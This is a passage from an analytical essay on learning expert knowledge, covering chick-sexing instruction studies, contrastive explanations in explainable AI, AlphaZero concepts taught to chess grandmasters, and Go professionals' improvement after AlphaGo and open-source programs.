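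Thornton thinks the philosophers' version distorts the facts. Sexers have to judge at once, because handling the chick changes the feature they are looking at. Citing R. D. Martin's history of the trade, he adds that sexers often learned with diagrams, which they stopped needing when the skill became second nature. Someone who no longer needs a diagram might sincerely report having no method. However, none of Biederman and Shiffrar's five professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams in training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their judgments. Four of the five had worked for the same company, so people trained elsewhere may have learned differently.

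### One minute of instruction

Biederman first came across the problem in a textbook figure of chick genitals. Its 18 pictures, originally from a 1941 article, showed males in one column and females in the other. He studied the figure on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference, and nearly all the psychologists he and Shiffrar asked had also failed. So correctly sorted examples were not enough to teach the difference, even to people who studied perception professionally.

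He and Shiffrar then found Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him sex several hundred, looking at each bead for about half a second, and asked him to circle the critical area in each of the 18 pictures. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male beads were convex and the female ones flat or concave. They sketched the shapes, and Carlson agreed that this difference distinguished the sexes. He had articulated part of his skill by pointing, and the researchers had codified it. Some sexers already described the difference roughly, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

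The receivers were 36 students and faculty members at two American universities who said they knew nothing about chick sexing. Their only relevant ability was seeing shapes in a photograph. Everyone first sorted the 18 pictures by intuition, knowing that half were male. Half of the group then spent about a minute reading a one-page instruction sheet. The instructions were to find the two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of each picture and look for the bead between their ends or just above them. A male's bead would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's would look either pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flattish. The sheet had two example drawings of each sex. Everyone then sorted the same pictures again in a different order, without being told which of their first answers were right.

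The instructed group improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. The uninstructed group fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, based on the 16 people whose results the researchers report. The five professionals scored 72%. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type of chick is, the instructed novices scored 89.8% and the professionals 84.1%.

Which pictures people got wrong is more informative than the totals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. A false account of a skill can still help learners, but it would be unlikely to lead them to make the experts' mistakes. All five professionals misjudged one female whose concave bead looked convex in the photograph, as one would expect if they rely on the bead's shape. The sheet therefore seems to be a faithful report of how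 experts judge most of these pictures, though it is probably incomplete for rare chicks. The sexers said they also matched birds to "types" they remembered, and Biederman and Shiffrar think they need to do this when the bead's shape is not apparent.

The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals, who averaged 24 years in the job. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types, and most of the professionals had reservations about judging from pictures at all. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure so that the bead swells and shrinks, which probably makes its shape easier to see. The experiment did not measure speed, and the novices never had to hold a chick, clear its vent and open it without hurting the chick. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job. Even 89.8% accuracy would have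 lost them money at the hatchery that charged 35 cents for a mistake.

The design has weaknesses too. The instructed people all came from one university and the uninstructed from the other, and the second test reused the pictures from the first. But the instructed group's gain was large, and seeing the pictures twice probably didn't cause it, since the uninstructed group got worse.

### Why comparison helps

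Two photographs of chicks differ in size, shading, lobe shape and much else. Any of these differences might indicate sex, and a learner who sees only males has even less information to judge by. Comparing a male with an otherwise similar female rules out most of these differences. The drawings on the instruction sheet made this comparison easier by showing little besides the bead, whereas the pictures in the textbook figure varied in many ways. Researchers have since used pairs of move sequences, one better and one worse, to look for concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero.

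The difference that a comparison isolates has to be one the receiver can see. A convex edge looks convex from almost any angle, and people notice such differences easily, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. Biederman and Shiffrar also give the example of a tank whose turret is completely curved at the rear, without notches, which means it belongs to the Warsaw Pact, not NATO. Someone who reads that rule can immediately sort the seven tanks in Biederman and Shiffrar's drawing. A rule that combines features, such as six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover, is far harder to learn. So the "eyes to see" that Gascoigne and Thornton require can be a modest ability, and the chick novices had it before training.

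The novices did not know where to look. Horsey argues that people learn to recognise dogs and chairs without lessons because something built in directs their attention to the right features. Nothing built in directs it to a chick's bead, so a teacher has to. He also notes that being told about a feature does not make someone an expert. A birdwatcher who has just learned that willow tits, unlike marsh tits, have a wing patch still checks for it consciously.

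Horsey's argument makes it unclear how much of the chick result was due to contrast. The sheet gave a location, a verbal rule, and drawings of both sexes, and no group received only one of these. Since Biederman had learned nothing from the sorted pictures until Carlson circled the beads, the location probably accounted for much of the result.

### The alternative the receiver had in mind

A chick is either male or female, so a male can only be contrasted with a female. Most decisions have many alternatives, and someone has to choose which to discuss. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that people who ask why something happened have a particular alternative in mind, called a foil, which they often leave unsaid.

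*Explainable AI* (2017), which draws on Miller's survey, gives the example of Mr Jones, who opened a window because he was hot. This explanation answers someone who expected him to leave the window shut, but not someone who expected him to turn on the air conditioner, since being hot would explain that equally well. A good answer mentions only what separates the event from the foil, the alternative it is contrasted with, so it can be short, and the person giving it need not know every cause. Miller adds that a foil indicates which part the asker does not understand. The foil should therefore come from what the receiver expected rather than from an AI system's second choice, which the receiver may never have considered.

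In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicts the foil. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that it suggested pilates. Resistance training might build more muscle, it explained, but pilates would do more for flexibility.

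To produce this, the researchers gave each exercise a score, w · g(x, y). Here g lists how well exercise y suits person x in intensity, goals and preferences, and w says how much each item counts. They estimated one set of weights from the judgements of a kinesiology expert and another from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The expert's weights normally picked the suggestion, and the laypeople's weights picked the foil. The system then compared the two exercises item by item, using the expert's weights:

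```
difference = w_expert ∘ g(x, suggestion) − w_expert ∘ g(x, foil)
```

The symbol ∘ means that the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Positive products are reasons for the suggestion, negative products are reasons for the foil, and the explanation leaves out zeros. GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

The analysis covered 628 non-expert online workers. Without help, people chose the best exercise only about 30% of the time. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The last five measured learning, and the researchers adjusted the scores for each person's performance on the first five.

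| Help during the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| Suggestion compared with the predicted lay choice | 47% |
| Suggestion compared with the participant's own answer, given first | 43% |
| Suggestion compared with a random exercise | 41% |
| Reasons for the suggestion only | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned more than people who saw only reasons for the suggestion (p = 0.02). The difference of eight points is less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted. The evidence that the foil has to be good is weaker. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Even a random exercise suited the person in some respects, which may be why the advantage wasn't clearer. The lay model's predictions were also rough. It was 69% accurate at judging which of two exercises a person would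 prefer, and in a separate check its foil matched the expert model's second choice in about 63% of cases.

Participants' own answers worked no better as foils than the prediction did, though they should have worked best if the best foil is whatever the receiver expected. People in the own-answer group also felt less competent and less free in their choices. This is not a clean test of Miller's idea, because participants who already agreed with the AI had no foil and saw only reasons for its suggestion.

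The contrast did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in four of the 14 middle questions, and people accepted these wrong suggestions 58% of the time whether they saw a predicted foil or only reasons for the suggestion. The foil was also wrong on those questions, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer. The explanations were apparently unfaithful too, since they cited the expert's weights for suggestions the lay model had picked.

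### When the system guesses the foil badly

The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this as an example of an answer to the wrong foil. Sutton's answer may have been true, but it explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the asker wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

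A bad guess can also remove the reason the receiver needed. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals, and so can print their reasons. Such a program might have six reasons for fetching its own staff card on the way to get coffee. If asked why it did that instead of borrowing a colleague's, it gives only two, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own. In a study with 104 usable responses, people who read contrastive explanations trusted a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone more than people who read full ones. But in one pancake scenario, readers preferred the full explanation. The contrastive one explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that readers had not expected tossing. His study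 measured trust and preference but did not test what people learned.

Showing people a foil can also influence their choice. When participants in the exercise study rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if they had seen it, and the effect was about as strong with a random foil as with a predicted one.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) leaves the guess to a language model, using a chatbot prompt that describes effective explanations as ones that predict the learner's likely foil. Besch and Gerstenberg's results give some reason for caution. They asked people what someone meant by a why-question in 15 short scenes, with three possible foils for each. People mostly chose the foil that others, knowing the outcome, thought could have happened instead. What others had expected beforehand predicted these choices less well. Llama-3.1-70B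 matched the most common human answer in 12 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two small models matched it in six and five, about what guessing would give. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they might do better if they could reason before answering, and newer models might also do better.

Winikoff's remedy is to let users state the foil. If they don't, his program keeps every reason relevant to any possible foil, which makes the explanation longer but avoids the pancake mistake. A clinician who had another drug in mind can easily state a foil, but someone who knows too little about a task to expect anything in particular can't, so the system has to choose the comparison for them.

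## Worked examples: AlphaZero's concepts and four chess grandmasters

A chess program that searches ahead constantly compares moves, choosing each one over others it has examined. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, is far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used its choices to look for ideas that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world. The players received only chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions as worked examples, without rules or explanations. A preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, October 2023), preceded the paper.

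There was some reason to think that people could understand AlphaZero's ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had shown that researchers can recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. That work focused on concepts people could already name, but Schut and colleagues wanted ones that had no name, so they could not start from human labels.

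### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and assigns each possible move a probability; these probabilities are called the policy. The search uses both outputs to explore a tree of moves and replies, recording how often it visited each branch and how well that branch turned out. It ends with one preferred line of play and many inferior ones.

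Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they assume that the network represents it as a direction in its activations. In practice this is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying every activation z by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. If AlphaZero chose a line because it brings about more of some concept, positions along that line should score higher than positions at the same depth in a line it rejected. The researchers therefore look for the v that solves this problem:

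```
minimise    ‖v‖₁
subject to  v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   for every step t up to T
```

Here z⁺(t) is the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is those after t moves of the rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so v contains little that the comparison does not need. The conditions as written are all met when every weight is zero, so a working version has to require the chosen line to score higher than the rejected one by some margin. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and standard software can find it.

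Suppose a layer had only three activations. Along the chosen line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (1, 4, 3), and along the rejected line they are (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy both conditions, since 5 is more than 3 and 4 is more than 2. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail at the first step. One layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, so a huge number of vectors would fit any single pair of lines. The researchers narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at its second move, third move and so on, each of which adds more conditions.

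Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. The researchers discarded pairs of lines with similar values and similar visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The method can find only concepts that a single direction can represent. It also assumes that one concept motivates a whole plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. A direction can also mix two things that tend to occur together. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), demonstrates this with artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When red objects were more often triangles, the direction for "red" overlapped with the one for "triangle", and a standard test then overstated how much redness mattered for recognising striped triangles. Schut found those directions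 by a different method, but a chess vector could have the same fault if, say, AlphaZero's sacrifices usually came when the opposing king was exposed.

### Which candidates survived

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, because they expected these to be the complex ones. They took two versions of the program that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 60% of the points. They searched for these ideas only in positions where the two versions preferred different moves.

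To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which leads to the choice of move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. Before the network processed them, the two sets of positions covered nearly the same number of directions (728 and 730). This is some evidence against the explanation that AlphaZero simply reaches more varied positions, though the count is a crude measure of variety.

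Each candidate vector then had to pass a teachability test. The researchers first collected prototypes, positions that exemplify the concept. They ran AlphaZero's search on new positions and kept those where the chosen line scored higher on the vector than a rejected line at every step. In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black and takes a long time, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

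Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during its training, as the student. They chose the latest version whose preferred move matched the final program's on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes, so the student could play chess but apparently did not know the concept. They trained it to imitate the final program's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on others it had not seen. The same student learned the concept more slowly when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student played the test positions as well as versions of AlphaZero that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

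A novelty test removed a further 27.1% of what remained. It asks whether a vector is easier to rebuild from directions common in AlphaZero's games or from directions common in human games. For a given number k of basis directions from each source, the score is the difference between two errors:

```
novelty = (error using k directions from human games)
        − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)
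```

The researchers kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. Together, the two filters let through fewer than 2% of candidates.

The novelty test is weaker than its name suggests, because it uses AlphaZero's network to represent both sets of games and covers what grandmasters played rather than what they know. A player may understand an idea but seldom have occasion to use it. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they saw no good way to judge novelty by description. Ordinary language makes any new idea sound related to old ones, and their method does not produce descriptions.

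### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, tried to learn AlphaZero's concepts. In the first phase, each tried to find the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried the same number of new positions for the same concepts. The positions were split at random between the first and third phases. Nobody told the players which positions shared a concept, so they had to notice any common idea themselves. Because the players had little time, each received a different set of concepts, 13 in all.

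| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 positions before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The published table gives the fourth player's later score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain matches 7 of 16.

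One of the published positions shows what the grandmasters had to learn. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3 (written 9.Be3), a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5, which moves the same bishop two squares further.

The bishop goes to g5, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had wanted. The bishop has taken two moves to get there instead of one, but Black has also used a move, so the position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn is on h6.

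Black castles, and a series of captures brings White's queen to d4. Black's knight then moves to g4, exposing the queen to capture by a bishop. White takes the knight anyway and lets Black capture the queen. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six, and gets no immediate attack, only a chance to keep developing pieces. According to AlphaZero's calculations, White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, though without that pawn White would be lost.

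The players were surprised by the combination of two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. In particular, White sacrifices the queen for a long-term advantage and has to prepare this four moves earlier with an innocent-looking bishop move. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may not capture the concept's full depth. As a verbal rule, it would be true but nearly useless, because a player could hardly find 9.Bg5 from it.

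The second published position for this concept looks quite different. White quietly moves the queen to d2, and some lines continue with a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed this move too, but explained it precisely after seeing the solution. The queen on d2 stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4, and stands better if White later plays b4, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". In the published comments, the grandmaster does not say what this position has in common with the one where the bishop goes to g5. The researchers could not say exactly either, and they admit that it may not be clear why the two positions form one concept.

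In similar comments, the players praised individual ideas as clever or new, described positions as "very complicated", and said one solution was "hard to spot" even after they had seen it. The grandmaster who studied the concept with 9.Bg5 went from solving none of four positions to solving two of four. This looks like what Gascoigne and Thornton call articulation without codification. The players seem to have learned something from the cases, at least some of the time, but nobody could put it into general words.

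Schut and colleagues tried to describe the new concepts in more general terms by building a graph that links them to concepts people had already labelled. The graph links this concept to "recapture" and to "space", the amount of the board a side controls. The link to space fits the examples, where White tends to gain room. It hints at the concept's meaning but would not help anyone choose a move.

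### How much the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues fairly describe the human study as preliminary and a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the standard error seems too small. Scores rose in eight cases, fell in two and stayed the same in three, for a net gain of 11 positions. Because each change is a whole number of positions, the ordinary formula cannot give a standard error much below 0.3, so the gain would be at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero. That is still fairly good evidence of improvement, but it is weaker if we count only the directions of change, since ten tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. Almost half of the total gain also came from one player, whose score could not fall because they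 had started with no correct answers.

The study had no control group. Instead, it used each player's first score as a baseline and divided the positions at random. Random division prevents a systematic bias towards easier positions at the end, but with only four positions per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been easier by chance. It also doesn't rule out that the players learned something more general. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might conclude that the answers in this study tend to be quiet, odd-looking moves, and stop playing the natural one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with grandmasters, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

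The comparison would have been fairer if some grandmasters had seen random positions from AlphaZero's games, with solutions, before the final test. The experiment with the student network included this control, but recruiting enough world champions for a second group would have been difficult.

A position counted as solved if the player's move matched AlphaZero's. The study therefore measured simulatability, and only indirectly whether the players became better at chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so moving closer to its choices is probably an improvement in most positions. But its preferred move is not always the only good one, so a sound alternative could be counted as wrong. The researchers also did not measure whether the players' results in real games changed. A human player may reasonably reject a line that is best only when followed up with AlphaZero's accuracy, and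 Schut and colleagues note that people also play to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy.

The lines the grandmasters saw came from AlphaZero's own search, not from a commentator, so they faithfully show what AlphaZero calculated. But the claim that a set of positions illustrates one concept, and that this concept led AlphaZero to choose its moves, comes from the researchers' method. The grandmasters' improvement supports that claim only if they learned the concept rather than a general taste for odd moves.

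Passing the teachability filter is weaker evidence that people can learn a concept than the filter's name implies. The student was a network with the same design as its teacher and was on its way to becoming the same program. A network can also learn from small numerical adjustments over 50 passes through the examples, while a grandmaster sees each position once or twice. The grandmasters made no gain on five of the 13 concepts, all of which had passed the filter. Chance may explain some of those five, since there were so few positions for each, but passing the filter clearly does not guarantee that even a world champion will learn a concept from four examples.

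Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters deliberately. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that teaching works best on things a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. They expected AlphaZero's ideas to lie within that range only for players at the edge of human knowledge. They also relied on these players to spot a pattern across examples without being told what it was, so the researchers did not have to develop a language for it. This fits Gascoigne and Thornton's view very well, because the grandmasters already had most of the knowledge an explanation would otherwise need to supply. They belong to a practice in which solving themed puzzles is a normal way to learn, and they can see what each move in a bare list threatens.

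### Weaker players

Schut and colleagues did not test ordinary players and suggest that other groups might need different teaching methods. Research on human learners gives some idea of how the teaching would have to change.

Novices often learn more from studying a problem with its solution worked out than from trying to solve it themselves. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect, and they usually explain it by the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A beginner in algebra who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 may use most of that capacity on trying things out, and have little left for noticing that the method of subtracting 5 from both sides and then dividing by 3 works for other equations too. A worked example removes the need to search for a solution. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional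 Implications* recommends giving novices examples with detailed solution steps, which help them build the mental patterns, or schemas, that they lack.

The advantage shrinks as learners gain knowledge and can become a disadvantage, which is called the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College cites a 2010 study by Oksa and colleagues in which people read extracts from a Shakespeare play. Novices understood the text better with a modern translation and explanatory notes beside each line, while Shakespeare experts did better with the plain text. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of an early paper on the effect, explains that experts already have schemas to guide them but still have to read the added guidance and connect it to what they know, which uses working memory for no benefit. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012)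 reports the same pattern in technical training, where experienced trainees may learn less than expected from otherwise effective instruction.

A recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. It confirmed that students with little prior knowledge learn more when they get more support, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. The article also offers a motivational explanation for the reversal. Support makes novices feel more competent, but experts may feel that it takes away some freedom.

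On this evidence, bare lines of moves were a sensible choice for the grandmasters, and notes might even have hindered them. Schut and colleagues also left explanations out because generated ones can be wrong. For a club player, the same material would hardly be a worked example, because it gives the problem and the answer but omits the steps between them that make worked examples useful to novices. Someone who sees the bishop go to g5 and then back to e3 might think that White has wasted a move, or might conclude that bishops belong on g5.

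A version for this player could show the later position twice, once with the black pawn on h6 and once without it, and state that White is better in the first and lost in the second. This would be a contrastive case, like the drawings of male and female chicks, and it would isolate the purpose of the bishop's detour. But a weak player still would not see why White is better with a queen missing. The chick-sexing novices could see that a bead was round, whereas the club player would have to accept AlphaZero's evaluation on trust. Perhaps more examples could teach that judgment, and others could teach whatever those examples presuppose, until the player was given something they could already see.

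AlphaZero's rejected lines might also be useful to players. The method needs them to find a concept, but the solutions shown to the grandmasters were the chosen lines. A player who would have moved the bishop straight to e3 wants to know what is wrong with that, and the rejected lines may contain the answer. Showing mistakes is apparently not enough by itself. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared flawed examples with correct ones or with problem solving. It found that people learned more from flawed examples when they received an explanation of the error, or a prompt to explain it themselves, than when they got neither. For future work, Schut and colleagues suggest something similar to showing rejected lines, a session in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero and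 see its replies. Each player would then supply the alternative to compare with AlphaZero's choice. A strong player could probably work out from the replies why a move fails, but a weak one might keep losing without knowing why.

AlphaZero cannot write the explanations, so a person would have to. One of the grandmasters could, much as a coach annotates a game for pupils, and the notes on the queen's move to d2 show that a grandmaster can do this well for a single position. But such notes would describe how the grandmaster understands the move, which may differ from how AlphaZero arrived at it. The medical reasons that Clancey added to MYCIN's rules had the same limitation.

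A large enough trial of annotated puzzles would be much easier to run with weaker players than with world champions, but a control group would be even more important. Schut and colleagues suspect that less experienced players are easier to prime, so a club player's score might rise only because the puzzles had taught them to expect strange moves.

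## Demonstrations: what Go and chess players learned from watching machines

Schut and colleagues selected instructive positions for the chess grandmasters, but the professional Go players who had earlier wanted to learn from AlphaGo had no such help. AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Professionals could replay AlphaGo's games, but DeepMind never released the program, so they could not find out what it would have played in other positions. In 2017, developers began to publish free programs that anyone could use to analyse any position. Professionals may not use computers during a match, and databases record the moves of their games going back decades, so researchers can look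 for changes in how well they played after AlphaGo's match and after the free programs appeared.

### Seventy years of professional games

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, as the judge. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player had actually made. The quality of a human move, in percentage points, was then:

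```
quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)
```

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player scores 97. Unlike the test the grandmasters took, this one gives nearly full credit for a good move that differs from the program's.

The researchers compared players with themselves over time and found that the quality of their moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. They also looked for the novel move in each game, meaning the first one that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Novel moves had been coming later and later as more games were recorded, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1. Before AlphaGo, novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards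 they were only about 0.1 points worse.

A player who gives up 0.6 fewer points per move saves 18 points over a game's first 60 moves, since each player makes 30 of them. An opponent who has improved equally cancels this advantage.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' openings. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Move quality improved for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of openings are new to the record by move 21. It also rose for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line, which a player who had learned only that line would not have prepared. When the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the record as if they had come before AlphaGo, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

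These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they are less effective at ruling out more limited memorising. A player who has memorised a program's second-choice move will not match its first choice, but will score almost as well. Go openings also consist largely of standard exchanges in the corners, which a player can memorise and reuse even when the whole-board position is new.

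The study treats the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single arrival of superhuman AI, so it can't show whether players learned from AlphaGo's games or from the programs they could query afterwards.

### Watching a program and questioning it

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), tried to separate the two. It analysed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, using a similar measure, the average loss in win rate compared with the move chosen by the program Leela Zero. It divided the games at AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and at the public release of Leela Zero in October 2017.

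In the 19 months when players could do little but watch, the gap between them and the program barely narrowed. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 showed no clear improvement in either period.

Many other things could have changed over those years, so the researchers looked for professionals who had missed the new programs. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where most are confined to a base and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with AI. If access to AI helped, the gap should have narrowed more for other players than for these soldiers. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, it narrowed by 0.08 points more for the other players (standard error 0.13), which is no evidence of an effect. After Leela Zero's release, it narrowed by 0.28 points more (standard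 error 0.09). Military service alone does not seem to explain this, since players who served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, did not fall significantly behind. A later version of the paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), followed the two groups month by month and found the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that players learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its "mere actions". The data fit this conclusion but do not establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect in the first period runs from a narrowing of about 0.34 points to a widening of about 0.18, so it includes the effect they found in the second period. They did not test whether the two effects differ.

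Before Leela Zero, the players also had little to watch. By the 2020 paper's count, AlphaGo won 64 online games against human champions after its match with Lee, and DeepMind published 50 games of AlphaGo against itself in May 2017, only five months before Leela Zero came out. With a program of their own, players could generate as many games as they liked. So they gained far more demonstrations at the same time as they gained the ability to ask questions, and they had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The soldiers missed all of this, as well as conversations with colleagues who were learning from the programs. The 2015 comparison cannot show how much those conversations mattered, because there were no new machine ideas to talk about then.

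The date of the improvement is uncertain too. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date it to February 2017, when an update gave Leela, an older public program, a learning algorithm like AlphaGo's. They examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games played from 2015 to 2019 by 1,241 professionals from several countries. Players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate per move before the update and about 0.76 points less after it.

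But most of that gain came well after February. In the researchers' model of the trend, the improvement was only 0.22 points in the second quarter of 2017 and then grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. The second quarter includes May, when DeepMind published AlphaGo's games against itself, so even this early gain could have come from watching. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, so they relied on indirect evidence. For example, players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to AI.

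The researchers also checked the effect of Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015, and found that professionals' play did not improve after it came out. Players could consult it as much as they liked, but it played far worse than they did.

Professionals seem to have improved little, if at all, while they could only watch programs play, and to have improved clearly once they could question them. The studies cannot establish how much of the difference came from the questioning.

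They also do not establish what the programs explained. For any position, Leela Zero and the tools built around it showed several promising moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to follow. A player could try a different move and see how much it lowered the estimate and how the program would exploit it. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said that a drop from 60% to 40% marks an error and one from 80% to 20% a critical mistake. He added that such figures had made the old practice of discussing a finished game with other players almost meaningless.

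It is generous to call this a reasoning process, because the program puts a number on the difference between its move and the player's but gives no reason for it. This is closer to a contrastive case in which the receiver chooses the foil, so the system doesn't have to guess it and risk guessing badly. The number and the punishing reply are faithful, because the program uses such estimates and continuations to choose its moves. Players have to work out the reason themselves and, as in chess, strong players are better placed to do that than weak ones.

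### Perfect play on request

For positions with few pieces, chess players have had an even better source to consult, the endgame database, which gives the result of perfect play in every position with a particular set of pieces. To build one, a computer starts from decided positions, such as checkmates. It then finds every position from which the winning side can move into one of these, and every position in which the losing side must. By repeating this, it labels each position as a draw or as a win in a certain number of moves. A player with a winning position will win by always choosing a move that shortens the win.

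In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used this method on the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess authorities had long believed that the side with the knight could often hold a draw by building a fortress near a corner. The database showed that the bishops almost always win, although it can take them up to 66 moves.

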